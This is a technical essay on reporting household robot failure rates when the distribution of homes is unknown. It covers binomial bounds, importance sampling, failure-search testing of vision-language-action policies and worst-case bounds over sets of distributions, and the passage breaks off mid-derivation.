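# Reporting robot failure rates when the distribution of homes is unknown

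## Why a robot's failure rate depends on which homes are counted

The failure rate of a household robot is the proportion of its attempts at household tasks that fail. It is an average over the places where the robot works, so it depends on the homes as well as the robot. A robot that clears the table reliably in one kitchen may drop plates in another, and the average depends on how often each kind of kitchen occurs. Nobody has measured how often each kind of home occurs, or how often each arrangement of furniture, light, clutter, people and pets occurs inside it. Without those frequencies, the failure rate "in homes" would have no settled value even if somebody knew exactly how the robot behaves in every home.

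*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a test that the robot maker Figure AI ran itself, in which the robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes new to it. Any run that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure. The same robot could have completed a different percentage in another 30 homes.

### Policy, trial, scene and base distribution

A policy is the learned controller that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take their instructions as sentences, such as "put the carrot on the plate". A trial is one attempt by the robot at one task from one starting scene, scored as success or failure.

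The scene is everything about the surroundings that can affect the trial. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) list many such influences, including lighting, surface colour, stray objects, table height, and things no camera shows, such as an object's mass or fragility. They formally define a task as an instruction, a function that marks each run 1 or 0, and a distribution of starting states. Under that definition, picking up a cup in a tidy kitchen is a different task from picking up a cup in a cluttered one, even though the instruction is the same.

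Write x for a scene and f(x) for the chance that the policy fails in a trial that starts from x. This is a chance and not a plain yes or no, because a policy may choose its movements partly at random and nobody can reset a real kitchen exactly. The base distribution P gives how often each scene occurs in real use. The failure rate is then

p(P) = E_P[f(x)] = Σ P(x) · f(x)

where E_P means the average over scenes, each scene counting in proportion to its frequency P(x), and Σ adds up over all scenes. This is the standard definition. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define a policy's mean performance as the same kind of average over a distribution of environments. The notation p(P) is a little heavier than a bare p, but it keeps both ingredients in view. The robot and the task determine f, while the customers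 and their homes determine P.

### Failing at the task and doing harm

The value of f also depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while setting it down. Two of the three observers called the run a failure, and the third called it a success. They recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test and having someone else apply them.

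Clear success criteria can still leave out harm. In one evaluation, the robot had to place an energy bar on a tray. A run succeeded if the bar ended up on the tray with the tray on the table, even if the robot collided with other items. The household benchmark B1K has the same gap. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that a robot can hit the furniture or damage the objects it is handling and still get full credit.

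A harmful failure is a trial in which the robot damages something or endangers someone, whether or not it finishes the job. Some task failures are harmless. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sorts failed pick-and-place trials into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, and treats a collision as a safety violation with zero tolerance but a timeout only as poor performance. Harmful successes are also common. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that on one simulated kitchen benchmark, 29–42% of trials, depending on the policy, broke at least one safety property, including some successful trials. Among other benchmarks, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports a success-but-unsafe rate, and *OopsieVerse* (2026) reports a safe-completion rate alongside the ordinary completion rate. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, ranking policies by success gives a different order from ranking them by safety, so neither rate can replace the other.

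The notation above uses two functions, one for task failure and one for harm, each with its own average under the same P. The mathematics is the same for both. Below, "failure" means task failure unless stated otherwise.

### Three types of home

An invented example shows how the failure rate depends on P, the distribution of homes. Homes come in three types. Type A is tidy and well lit, type B has ordinary clutter, and type C combines several conditions the policy handles badly, such as dim rooms, narrow gaps and a dog. All homes of the same type have the same failure rate per task. A pilot programme gives an estimate of how common each type is, and every household gives the robot ten tasks a day.

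| Home type | Share of homes in the pilot | Failure rate per task | Failures at ten tasks a day | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | about one in 100 days | 0.07 points |
| B | 28% | 1% | about one in 10 days | 0.28 points |
| C | 2% | 20% | two a day | 0.40 points |

The contributions add up to an average failure rate of 0.75%, or about one failure in 13 days, but no household in the example experiences that rate. The robot fails less than a seventh as often as the average in type A homes, and almost 27 times as often as the average in type C homes. Only one home in fifty is type C, but these homes account for more than half of all failures.

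The average failure rate changes with the share of each home type, even if the robot stays the same. If type C makes up 10% of homes and type A 62%, the average rises to 2.34%. If type C makes up only 1% and type A 71%, it falls to 0.55%. Each percentage point of homes that moves from type A to type C adds about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, so the average depends mostly on type C's share, which is the smallest and hardest to estimate.

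Weighting each type of home by its share of homes assumes that all households use the robot equally often. P describes how often scenes occur in use, so a household that uses the robot more should count for more. If type C households gave the robot twenty tasks a day instead of ten, the average failure rate per task would be 1.13%, even though the robot and the homes were the same.

The rates in the example are much lower than today's robots achieve, and a single test may show a smaller gap than the one between A and C. But robots' results do differ between homes in simulation. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a model called Gemma passed 42.0% of home–task pairs in ten further homes, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results in the main test house. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), one policy reached its goal 70.9% of the time in one layout and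 47.5% in another.

### What a run of trials can show

Suppose a tester draws scenes at random from P, runs one trial in each, and counts k failures in n trials. If the trials are independent, each fails with the same overall probability p = p(P), and k follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k failures) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The tester knows k and n and wants to estimate p. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the largest p at which k or fewer failures would have at least a 5% chance of occurring. If the whole test were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

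If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.75% takes about 400.

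The rule is familiar from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulators requiring it for side effects that no trial participant has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. Robot tests often have fewer than 30 trials. Badithela and colleagues put the typical study at 20 to 40, and even after 40 flawless trials the true failure rate could be about 7%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound on the success rate of 83.2%, using the slightly stricter two-sided convention. It adds that such bounds do not establish robustness when the distribution shifts.

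That last limitation matters more here than the small samples do, because running more trials doesn't remove it. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use a tighter version of the binomial bound in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* They specify that the outcome of one trial must not influence another and that the distribution must not change during the test. A sunset that changes the light between trials would break the second condition. They write that their bounds are "valid for the environment the samples were drawn from".

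One experiment shows how narrow an environment can be. It tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, using tabletops with extra objects. With no other red object in view, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%. Each bound is correct for its own setting, but the policy's success rate in a given home depends on how often a second red object is near the sink, and running more trials in either setting would not measure that.

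Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting scenes. After someone reorganised the lab, they set up the same four scenes again and the policy succeeded in 0 of 8 trials. If its chance of success had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Something had changed that the evaluators had not considered part of the scene.

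In the A/B/C example, a manufacturer that runs 400 trials, all in type A homes, has about a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If it sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. This bound is correct for type A homes, and rather cautious, but a type C household that applies it to its own home will still have two failures a day. Running 4,000 trials in type A homes would tighten the bound without giving that household any more information about its own risk.

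A pilot also gives only a rough estimate of P. If the pilot covered 50 homes, the 2% share for type C comes from a single home. The two-sided 95% binomial interval for that share runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. If type A's share rises or falls to offset the change in type C's, the average failure rate ranges from about 0.36% to 2.5%. Even this range assumes that the 50 homes were drawn at random from all the homes where the robot will work, and homes that volunteer for a pilot probably aren't a random sample.

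### Importance sampling and why it needs the base distribution

Testing in homes drawn at random from P is wasteful when failures are rare. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) shows that the number of trials needed is about 1/(p · δ²), where p is the failure rate and δ is the relative error the tester will accept. For a failure rate of 0.1% and an error of 10%, that is 100,000 trials, nearly all of them successes that provide very little information.

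Importance sampling is the standard way round this cost. The tester deliberately visits difficult scenes more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a proposal distribution q that puts more of the trials where failures are likely.
2. Draw N scenes from q, run a trial in each, and record y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 for a success.
3. Give each trial the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), which is below 1 for scenes the test visited too often and above 1 for scenes it visited too seldom.
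4. Add up w(x) · y over all the trials and divide by N.

The correction works because q cancels. A scene x appears in the test with frequency q(x), the robot fails in it with probability f(x), and its result is weighted by P(x)/q(x). Multiplying the three gives P(x) · f(x), which is that scene's term in the failure rate.

In the example, suppose the tester runs 3,000 trials, 1,000 in each type of home, so that q is one third for each. The expected failures are 1 in type A, 10 in type B and 200 in type C. Without weights, the failure rate is 211 in 3,000, or 7.0%, which overstates the average because type C homes made up a third of the test. The weights are 0.70 ÷ ⅓ = 2.1 for type A, 0.84 for type B and 0.06 for type C. The weighted failures are 2.1 + 8.4 + 12 = 22.5, and dividing by 3,000 gives the correct average of 0.75%.

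*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate. The team ran 50 trials, with extra weight on scenes where a learned model predicted trouble, and estimated that their improved policy fails 3.72% of the time, compared with 11.15% for the original. Because some trials counted for far more than others, the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval around the 3.72% estimate runs from 1.31% to 6.63%.

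The binomial formula also doesn't apply to weighted trials, because each one contributes its weight or zero instead of one or zero. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) replace the binomial bound with one that depends on the largest possible weight. They keep that weight small by drawing a fixed share of the trials from P itself. If half come from P, no weight can exceed 2.

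All of this requires knowing P, the real distribution, because P is the numerator of every weight. Beck and Zuev, who write about bridges in earthquakes and aircraft in turbulence, assume a probability model of the disturbance that an engineer can easily sample from. Dietrich and colleagues assume that they can compute the density of the real distribution, and their safeguard against large weights requires samples from it. For He and colleagues, P is a distribution over a finite pool of candidate scenes, and they warn that the pool may not match the scenes a robot meets in deployment.

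For homes, the numerator of each weight, P, is unknown. Replacing the pilot's shares with 62%, 28% and 10% changes the weights to 1.86, 0.84 and 0.30 and the estimate to 2.34%, even though the 3,000 trials and 211 failures are the same. The test records give no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. Some versions of the method divide by the sum of the weights, so P need only be right up to a constant factor, but the tester still has to specify how much more common one type of home is than another, which is unknown.

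Beck and Zuev also require q to be above zero wherever a failure can occur under P, because weighting cannot account for scenes that were never tested. A tester who did not know about type C homes would divide the trials between types A and B, weight them correctly by the pilot's shares, and get 0.35%, less than half the true average. Without a list of the scenes that occur in homes, nobody can check that q covers them.

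The trials estimate the failure rate within each type of home that the tester visited, whatever share of homes each type makes up. Based on those rates alone, the average failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every home is type A, to 20%, if every home is type C. A tester who does not know P can still make three kinds of claim. A falsification claim is that the robot fails in a particular scene, found by searching, and does not cover how often that scene occurs. A bound over an ambiguity set is a number that the failure rate stays below for every base distribution in a stated set. A claim from a hierarchical model is an estimate of how much failure rates vary from home to home, based on trials in a sample of homes.

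## Searching for failures without probabilities

Falsification starts from an allowed set X of scenes, such as every arrangement of up to five objects on a kitchen table in daylight or lamplight. The tester looks for a scene x in X where the robot fails, and doesn't need the base distribution P to do so. One failure disproves the claim that the robot never fails in X.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two tasks that do need P. One is estimating the failure rate. The other is finding the most likely failure, the scene with the largest P(x) among those that end in failure.

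In the A/B/C example, under the pilot's shares, a failure is most likely to occur in a type C home, because type C contributes 0.40 of the 0.75 percentage points. If type C's share is 1% instead of 2%, its contribution falls to 0.20 points, and a failure is most likely in a type B home, which contributes 0.28. The falsification claim, that the robot fails in type C homes, is true in both cases.

One trial can refute the rule "the arm never touches the vase", but no trial can refute "the robot eventually puts the cup away", because the robot might still do it after the tester stops watching. Adding a time limit makes the second rule refutable. In *ROBOGATE*, for example, a pick-and-place trial counts as a failure if it isn't finished within 15 seconds.

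### The search loop

The tester describes each scene by a list of numbers, such as an object's mass, its position on the table and the brightness of the lamp, and sets an allowed range for each. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for each parameter.
2. Build that scene, usually in a simulator, and run the policy in it.
3. Score how close the trial came to failure.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values, until the budget runs out.

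The score helps the tester choose where to search next. Suppose the robot has to carry a cup past a vase. Ten safe trials look identical if the tester records only whether the arm hit the vase, but measuring the smallest gap between arm and vase shows which trials came closest to a collision. A trial with a gap of 3 cm is a better place to continue from than one with a gap of 12 cm.

Corso and colleagues describe how to get such a score from a formal rule. One of their examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The score for a flight is then

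min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100)

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations at time t. The maximum is there because either separation is enough to keep the aircraft safe, and the minimum picks out the most dangerous moment. The score is below zero exactly when the flight broke the rule. Most of the robot studies below have a coarser signal: whether the trial failed, or how many of a few repeated trials did.

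### Choosing the next scene

Random search does not use the scores. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) randomly varied ten properties of a simulated tabletop, including the type, position and orientation of the objects, the light and the camera. It generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and used them to test seven models. Failures were common even on the easiest task, picking up an object, where the best model succeeded in 34.4% of 1,000 scenes. In scenes that the models had passed, changing only the light lowered the pass rate to 61.3%, and instead moving the camera by up to 5 cm and turning it by up to 5 degrees lowered it to 34.0%.

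Random search becomes slow when failures are rare. Optimisation instead uses the scores to move towards failures. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches over 25 parameters that set object positions, the camera, the light source and colours. Its optimiser keeps a bell-shaped distribution over these parameters, draws eight scenes from it, runs the policy four times in each, and shifts the distribution towards the scenes with more failures.

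An optimiser that only maximises failures tends to return many versions of the same fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore sorted scenes into cells according to the policy's internal activations at the start of a trial. They gave a scene a high score if the policy failed in it more often than in earlier scenes from the same cell, or if that cell had produced few failures so far. On π0.5, the most robust of their three models, this search found more failing scenes in 3,200 trials than plain optimisation did.

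A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that predicts which untried scenes will fail. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, trained one during the search on the object, position and orientation in every scene tried so far. One version of their method scores each candidate scene as

α · (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance to the nearest scene already tried)

with the distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α starts near 0 and rises to at most 0.85, so the search explores first and pursues predicted failures later.

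Each search ran 200 tests and was repeated ten times, on four models whose task was to pick up one of seven objects. For NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6, 35.6% of random tests failed. Choosing tests only to differ from one another barely changed the failure rate, to 36.5%, while the best surrogate method reached 65.3%, so the gain came from predicting failures and not from variety. For the weaker model OpenVLA, there was little room to raise the failure rate because 95.3% of random tests already failed.

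In *VLAMotor*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) predicted failures from the training data instead. They took candidate scenes from Wang and colleagues' random generator and measured each one's distance from the model's training examples, using the activations just before the model outputs an action. They kept the most distant candidates and dropped near-duplicates. Across four tasks, three models failed 1,108 of the 1,200 selected tests. The two models that the random generator also supports failed 723 of 800 selected tests, compared with 669 of 800 random ones. The gain is modest because these models already fail most random tests.

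*ROBOGATE* searches for the boundary between success and failure. The search covers eight physical parameters of a pick-and-place task: friction, mass, centre of mass, object size, joint error, number of obstacles, shape and placement. The first stage spread 20,000 simulated trials evenly over the allowed ranges, half with a Franka arm and half with another arm, both under scripted controllers. The second stage ran 10,000 more Franka trials in the region where success rates were between 30% and 70%.

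The result is a map of where the controller stops working. According to the fitted equation, a 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for an even chance of success, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't follow from its own equation.)

A language model that writes code can also run the search. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a coding agent runs the policy from varied starting conditions, compares failed runs with successful ones to diagnose the fault, and writes a small program that performs the task correctly from the starting conditions where the policy failed. However, a coding agent may build scenes that make no sense. *X2Real* (2026) reports that language models often produce invalid configurations when they work directly with simulator code, so it has the agent edit a text description of the scene instead.

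### What a found failure proves

A failed trial in scene x proves that f(x), the chance of failure there, is above zero. That is a weak claim, since even type A homes have a failure rate of 0.1%. A failure becomes informative if it recurs when the tester repeats the scene, and if the scene could occur in a home.

Scenes that fail in a long search need to be run again because some will have failed by chance. A budget of 3,200 trials, at four trials per scene, covers 800 scenes. If a policy failed 25% of the time in every scene, about 40 scenes would still show three or four failures out of four. A tester who reported those 40 as the policy's weak spots would be reporting noise. To avoid this, the tester can rerun each scene the search found and count only the new trials. Liao and colleagues did something similar after retraining their models, when they took every test that still failed and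 ran it five more times.

Realism is harder to check, because most searches run in simulators. *ROBOGATE* reports that a version of GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, but in none of 68 scenes built in another simulator. A scripted controller completed all 68, so the scenes were feasible. The model failed even with standard lighting and a centred object, and the paper attributes the failures to differences in rendering, physics and scene design. These results show how the model performs in that simulator, but not whether a real arm would miss the same objects.

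Liao and colleagues rebuilt 80 generated tests around a physical Franka arm, and π0.5 failed all 80. After retraining, it passed 46, so at least those 46 were possible. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but a model that failed every test might have failed in easy scenes too, in which case the search had little to do with the failures.

Some testers now replace the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from the robot's last action. The same doubt applies to world models. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares a policy's failures in a world model with its failures in a reference simulator or on a physical robot, with the same instruction and starting conditions.

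### The share of failing tests is not a failure rate

Suppose an effective search over the three types of home spends 90 of its 100 tests on type C. About 18 tests will fail, nearly all of them in type C homes. That 18% failure rate is 24 times the true average of 0.75%. The equal split in the importance-sampling example gave 7.0%, so a less effective search makes the same robot look safer. Importance sampling could correct both figures, but calculating its weights requires P.

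The same thing happens with real models:

| Controller | Source of the tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Zhao and colleagues) | Standard benchmark scenes | 98.4% |
| π0.5 | Failing scenes from random changes | 77.4% |
| π0.5 | Failing scenes from plain optimisation | 55.0% |
| π0.5 | Failing scenes from optimisation with variety | 38.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 (Kanwal and colleagues) | Random scenes | 64.4% |
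| GR00T-N1.6 | Surrogate-guided scenes | 34.7% |
| Scripted Franka controller (*ROBOGATE*) | Even spread over the ranges | 33.3% |
| Scripted Franka controller | Region near the failure boundary | 63.9% |

"Failing scenes" in the table are those in which the model failed some but not all of its four trials. The Franka controller's success rate rose in the second stage because the first stage had included many hopeless combinations.

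Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped" from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the tests had changed. Liao and colleagues are more careful and point out that a higher failure rate in their results means more effective tests, not a worse model.

Comparing two robots by their shares of failing tests is also unreliable, because a guided search gives each robot its own tests. It is fairer to run every robot on every set of scenes the searches found. Zhao and colleagues did this with the original and retrained versions of each model.

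### Why "percentage of parameter space" assumes a distribution

A tester might report the percentage of the parameter space in which the robot fails, which seems to avoid both P and the habits of the search. *ROBOGATE*, for instance, puts only 0.35% of the Franka arm's configurations in its safe zone, where the success rate is at least 70%. But a percentage of space is itself an average over a distribution. If each scene either always fails or never does, then

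volume of failing scenes ÷ volume of X = p(U)

where U is the uniform distribution, under which all parameter values are equally common. Nobody has shown that homes are like that.

The answer also depends on the scale. The friction coefficient in *ROBOGATE* runs from 0.05 to 1.2, and the first stage draws it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the trials have friction below about 0.245. A robot that failed exactly when friction was below 0.245 would fail in 50% of the space on that scale, but in only 17% on a linear scale. Raising the top of the range to 2.4 would cut the linear figure to 8% without improving the robot.

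Zhao and colleagues saw the effect of the ranges when they drew all 25 parameters evenly from the full ranges their simulator allowed, instead of from values near the standard scene. One model they tested, π0-FAST, succeeds in 96.8% of standard trials. With the wider draws, it failed so consistently that no scene produced both successes and failures.

### What finding nothing proves

If eight parameters can each take ten values, there are 10⁸ (100 million) possible scenes. The 30,000 trials in *ROBOGATE* took just under 14 hours on one workstation. At that pace, trying every scene once would take about five years. The 20,000 Franka trials in *ROBOGATE* could cover at most 0.02% of the combinations. With 25 parameters, there would be 10²⁵ scenes, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of them.

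Failures that need several conditions at once are the easiest to miss, and such combinations define type C homes. Suppose a failure occurs only when five parameters each fall in a particular tenth of their range. The failure takes up one hundred-thousandth of the parameter space, and the chance that 20,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. A guided search may do better, but only if nearby scenes show some sign of trouble.

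If the tests are independent random draws and none fails, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, 0.015% for 20,000 tests, but only for the distribution that the tester drew from. The situations in which the robot fails could be far more common in real homes. The bound does not apply to a guided search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

Without a distribution, the tester can draw conclusions about untested scenes only by assuming something that connects them to the tested ones. Corso and colleagues discuss measures of coverage for this purpose. One is dispersion, the radius r of the largest ball in X that contains no test, so every scene lies within r of a tested one.

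Coverage alone is not enough, because a robot could fail between two tests however close they are. The tester also needs smoothness. Suppose the safety score c changes by at most L for each unit of distance between scenes. Then for any scene x and the nearest tested scene xᵢ,

c(x) ≥ c(xᵢ) − L · r

If every tested scene scored at least m above the failure threshold and L · r is smaller than m, then no scene in X can fail, whatever the distribution P on X.

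It is rarely achievable for a household robot. With eight parameters, halving r takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many tests. Smoothness is also doubtful, because a small change in friction can decide whether a gripped object stays in place or slips. The shirt-folding policy that stopped working after someone reorganised the lab suggests that L can be very large, or that the list of parameters was incomplete.

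Robot studies measure coverage much less strictly. Wang and colleagues report 100% coverage after 1,000 tests and conclude that their scenes are sufficient, but their measure counts only the target object's position on the table. One test at a given position covers it, regardless of the lighting, the camera and the other objects. Kanwal and colleagues use the same measure. For GR00T-N1.6, random and surrogate-guided search both reached about 86% coverage, even though the guided search found nearly twice as many failures.

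### If every robot fails somewhere

Falsification is useful in practice because engineers can repair the failures it finds. Liao and colleagues had a language-model agent turn failed runs into successful ones by combining ready-made corrections, such as locating the object again or adjusting the gripper's width. They then retrained their three models on the resulting runs. The retrained models passed 683 of 1,200 new tests, compared with 92 of 1,200 for the originals. Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5 on its own occasional successes in difficult scenes, and its success rate in similar held-out scenes rose from 38.0% to 81.8%.

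That second repair lowered the success rate in standard scenes from 98.4% to 95.6%. In a home with only standard and difficult scenes, the retrained model would fail less often overall only if difficult scenes made up more than about 6% of use. Deciding whether this repair was worth making therefore requires P, even though finding the fault didn't.

A bare list of failures may not distinguish the best robot on the market from the worst, because every robot fails somewhere. If X is wide enough, a tester can always find a room too dark or a pan too heavy. Testers can much reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which scenes count and how bad each kind of failure is.

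Several of the studies limit the scenes that can be tested. Wang and colleagues ruled out tasks such as balancing an apple on a ball. They let the light vary from a twentieth to twenty times its normal strength, after checking that people could still recognise the images at both extremes. Zhao and colleagues used a program that repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two apart, the program moves them as little as possible to put them next to each other again.

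Separate ranges for each parameter are not enough, because they can allow combinations that no real object has. The ranges in *ROBOGATE* allow a box 2 cm across that weighs 2 kg, and a solid cube of that size and weight would be about eleven times as dense as osmium, the densest metal. The paper acknowledges that mass and size are related in real objects.

Setting limits like these requires judging what can happen in a home, which is much easier than estimating how often it happens. The limits can also hide faults. Zhao and colleagues give a scene a failure score of zero if all four trials fail, because they need some successes for retraining. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time therefore has a 66% chance of scoring zero and looking harmless. Scoring these scenes zero makes sense for collecting training data, but a safety report should list them first. A better filter is whether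 a person or another controller can complete the task, which removes impossible scenes and keeps difficult ones.

Robots with the same number of failures can differ in how severe those failures are. In *ROBOGATE*, the retrained GR00T N1.6 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, each failed all 68 scenes. GR00T missed the object every time but had no collisions, while SmolVLA had collisions in 66 scenes. Both would be useless in a kitchen, but SmolVLA's collisions would also make it dangerous.

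Testers can compare robots by the worst failure they find in each, or by how far a scene has to depart from an ordinary one before the robot breaks something, provided they use the same allowed set, number of trials and severity scale. The comparison still depends on how good the search was, so the report should name the search method and budget. The failing scenes are also worth keeping because they show what an ambiguity set ought to include.

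## Computing a failure bound over a set of possible distributions

A list of failing scenes becomes a bound on the failure rate once the tester limits how common those scenes could be. The limit takes the form of an ambiguity set 𝒬, and the worst-case rate is the highest failure rate that any distribution in it produces:

p*(𝒬) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[f(x)]

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no E_Q[f] exceeds. If the true base distribution belongs to 𝒬, the true failure rate is at most p*(𝒬), even if we don't know which member of 𝒬 is the true one.

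The largest possible set contains every distribution. An average can't exceed the highest value being averaged, so E_Q[f] is at most the failure rate in the worst scene, and it equals that rate when Q puts all its weight on that scene. Computing the bound over all distributions therefore means finding the worst scene. In the A/B/C example the bound is 20%, the rate if every home were type C. The smallest set contains only the pilot's shares and gives 0.75%.

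*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys methods for sets in between. It traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much of a product to stock when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by those two values always includes some implausible distributions. Many later methods instead use all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution.

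The reference P below uses the pilot's shares of the home types, which are 70%, 28% and 2%. The radii are illustrative, because choosing a radius for real homes requires separate evidence. All four calculations change only these shares. They assume that the robot's failure rate in type C homes is 20% everywhere, so they don't cover a population whose type C homes are harder than the pilot's.

### Total variation: a fixed share of homes changes type

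The total variation distance between two distributions is

TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

It is the share of homes that would have to change type to turn P into Q. With a radius of ε, the worst case takes a share ε from the scenes with the lowest failure rate and gives it to the scene with the highest. As long as the safest type makes up at least ε of homes,

p* = p(P) + ε · (f_max − f_min)

With ε = 0.05, five homes in every hundred change from type A to type C, so type C's share rises from 2% to 7%. The worst-case failure rate is 0.75% + 0.05 × (20% − 0.1%) = 1.745%.

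### A cap on the density ratio

A second kind of set limits how much more common any scene can be under Q than under the reference P, by requiring Q(x)/P(x) ≤ κ for every x. A cap of κ = 2 means no type of home is more than twice as common among customers as in the pilot. For continuous quantities such as brightness, the density ratio dQ/dP replaces the ratio of shares.

To find the worst case, the tester starts with the highest failure rate and raises each share to its cap until the shares add up to 100%. Type C doubles to 4%, type B doubles to 56%, and type A gets the remaining 40%:

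0.04 × 20% + 0.56 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.1% = 0.80% + 0.56% + 0.04% = 1.40%

The same number is the average failure rate in the worst-served half of the pilot's homes, which consists of all the type C and type B homes and some type A ones. In general, a cap of κ gives the average over the worst-served share 1/κ. A cap of 10 gives 4.8%, the average over the worst tenth, and a cap of 50 gives 20%, the average over the worst fiftieth, which consists only of type C homes. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025) uses it to describe the people a public policy harms most.

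The average also has a formula with a single unknown, called its dual:

p* = min over c of { c + κ · E_P[max(f(x) − c, 0)] }

Any value of c gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds is exact. Here c = 0.1% gives 0.1% + 2 × (0.28 × 0.9% + 0.02 × 19.9%) = 1.40%.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x))

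KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P and grows as they differ. The order matters because KL(P‖Q) is generally a different number. A KL set does not limit each type's share separately, and making a rare type more common uses little of the radius. For example, doubling type C's share from 2% to 4% and shrinking the others in proportion gives a divergence of about 0.008. Doubling type B's share from 28% to 56% in the same way gives about 0.17, over twenty times as much.

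For a radius ρ, the dual again has one unknown, a positive number λ:

p* = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · ln E_P[exp(f(x)/λ)] }

A short argument shows why the right-hand side is an upper bound. For a given λ, define a reweighted distribution Q_λ by multiplying each P(x) by exp(f(x)/λ) and rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. Writing out the divergence between any Q and this Q_λ gives

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f]/λ + ln E_P[exp(f/λ)]

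A KL divergence is never negative, so E_Q[f] is at most λ · KL(Q‖P) + λ · ln E_P[exp(f/λ)]. Every Q in the set has KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, so E_Q[f] is at most λρ + λ · ln E_P[exp(f/λ)]. This bound is exact when λ is chosen so that KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, the best λ in the example is about 0.138. The multipliers are then 1.007 for type A, 1.075 for type B and 4.24 for type C. After rescaling, the shares are 64.6%, 27.6% and 7.8%, and the worst-case rate is 0.065% + 0.276% + 1.556%, or about 1.9%. A poor choice of λ still gives a valid but loose bound. For example, λ = 1 gives 5.8%.

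### Wasserstein distance: moving homes towards failure

Unlike a ratio cap or KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance takes account of which types of home resemble each other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The tester first chooses a distance d(x, z) between scenes. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is then the smallest possible total, over all ways of turning P into Q, of each share moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

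Suppose that A and B are one unit apart, B and C are one unit apart, and A and C are two units apart. With a radius of 0.05, the worst case uses the whole radius on the move that adds most to the failure rate per unit of distance. Moving homes from B to C adds 19 percentage points per unit, from A to C 19.9 ÷ 2 = 9.95 points, and from A to B only 0.9. The worst case therefore moves 5% of all homes from B to C, which changes the shares to 70%, 23% and 7% and gives a failure rate of 0.07% + 0.23% + 1.40% = 1.70%.

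The dual has one unknown here too:

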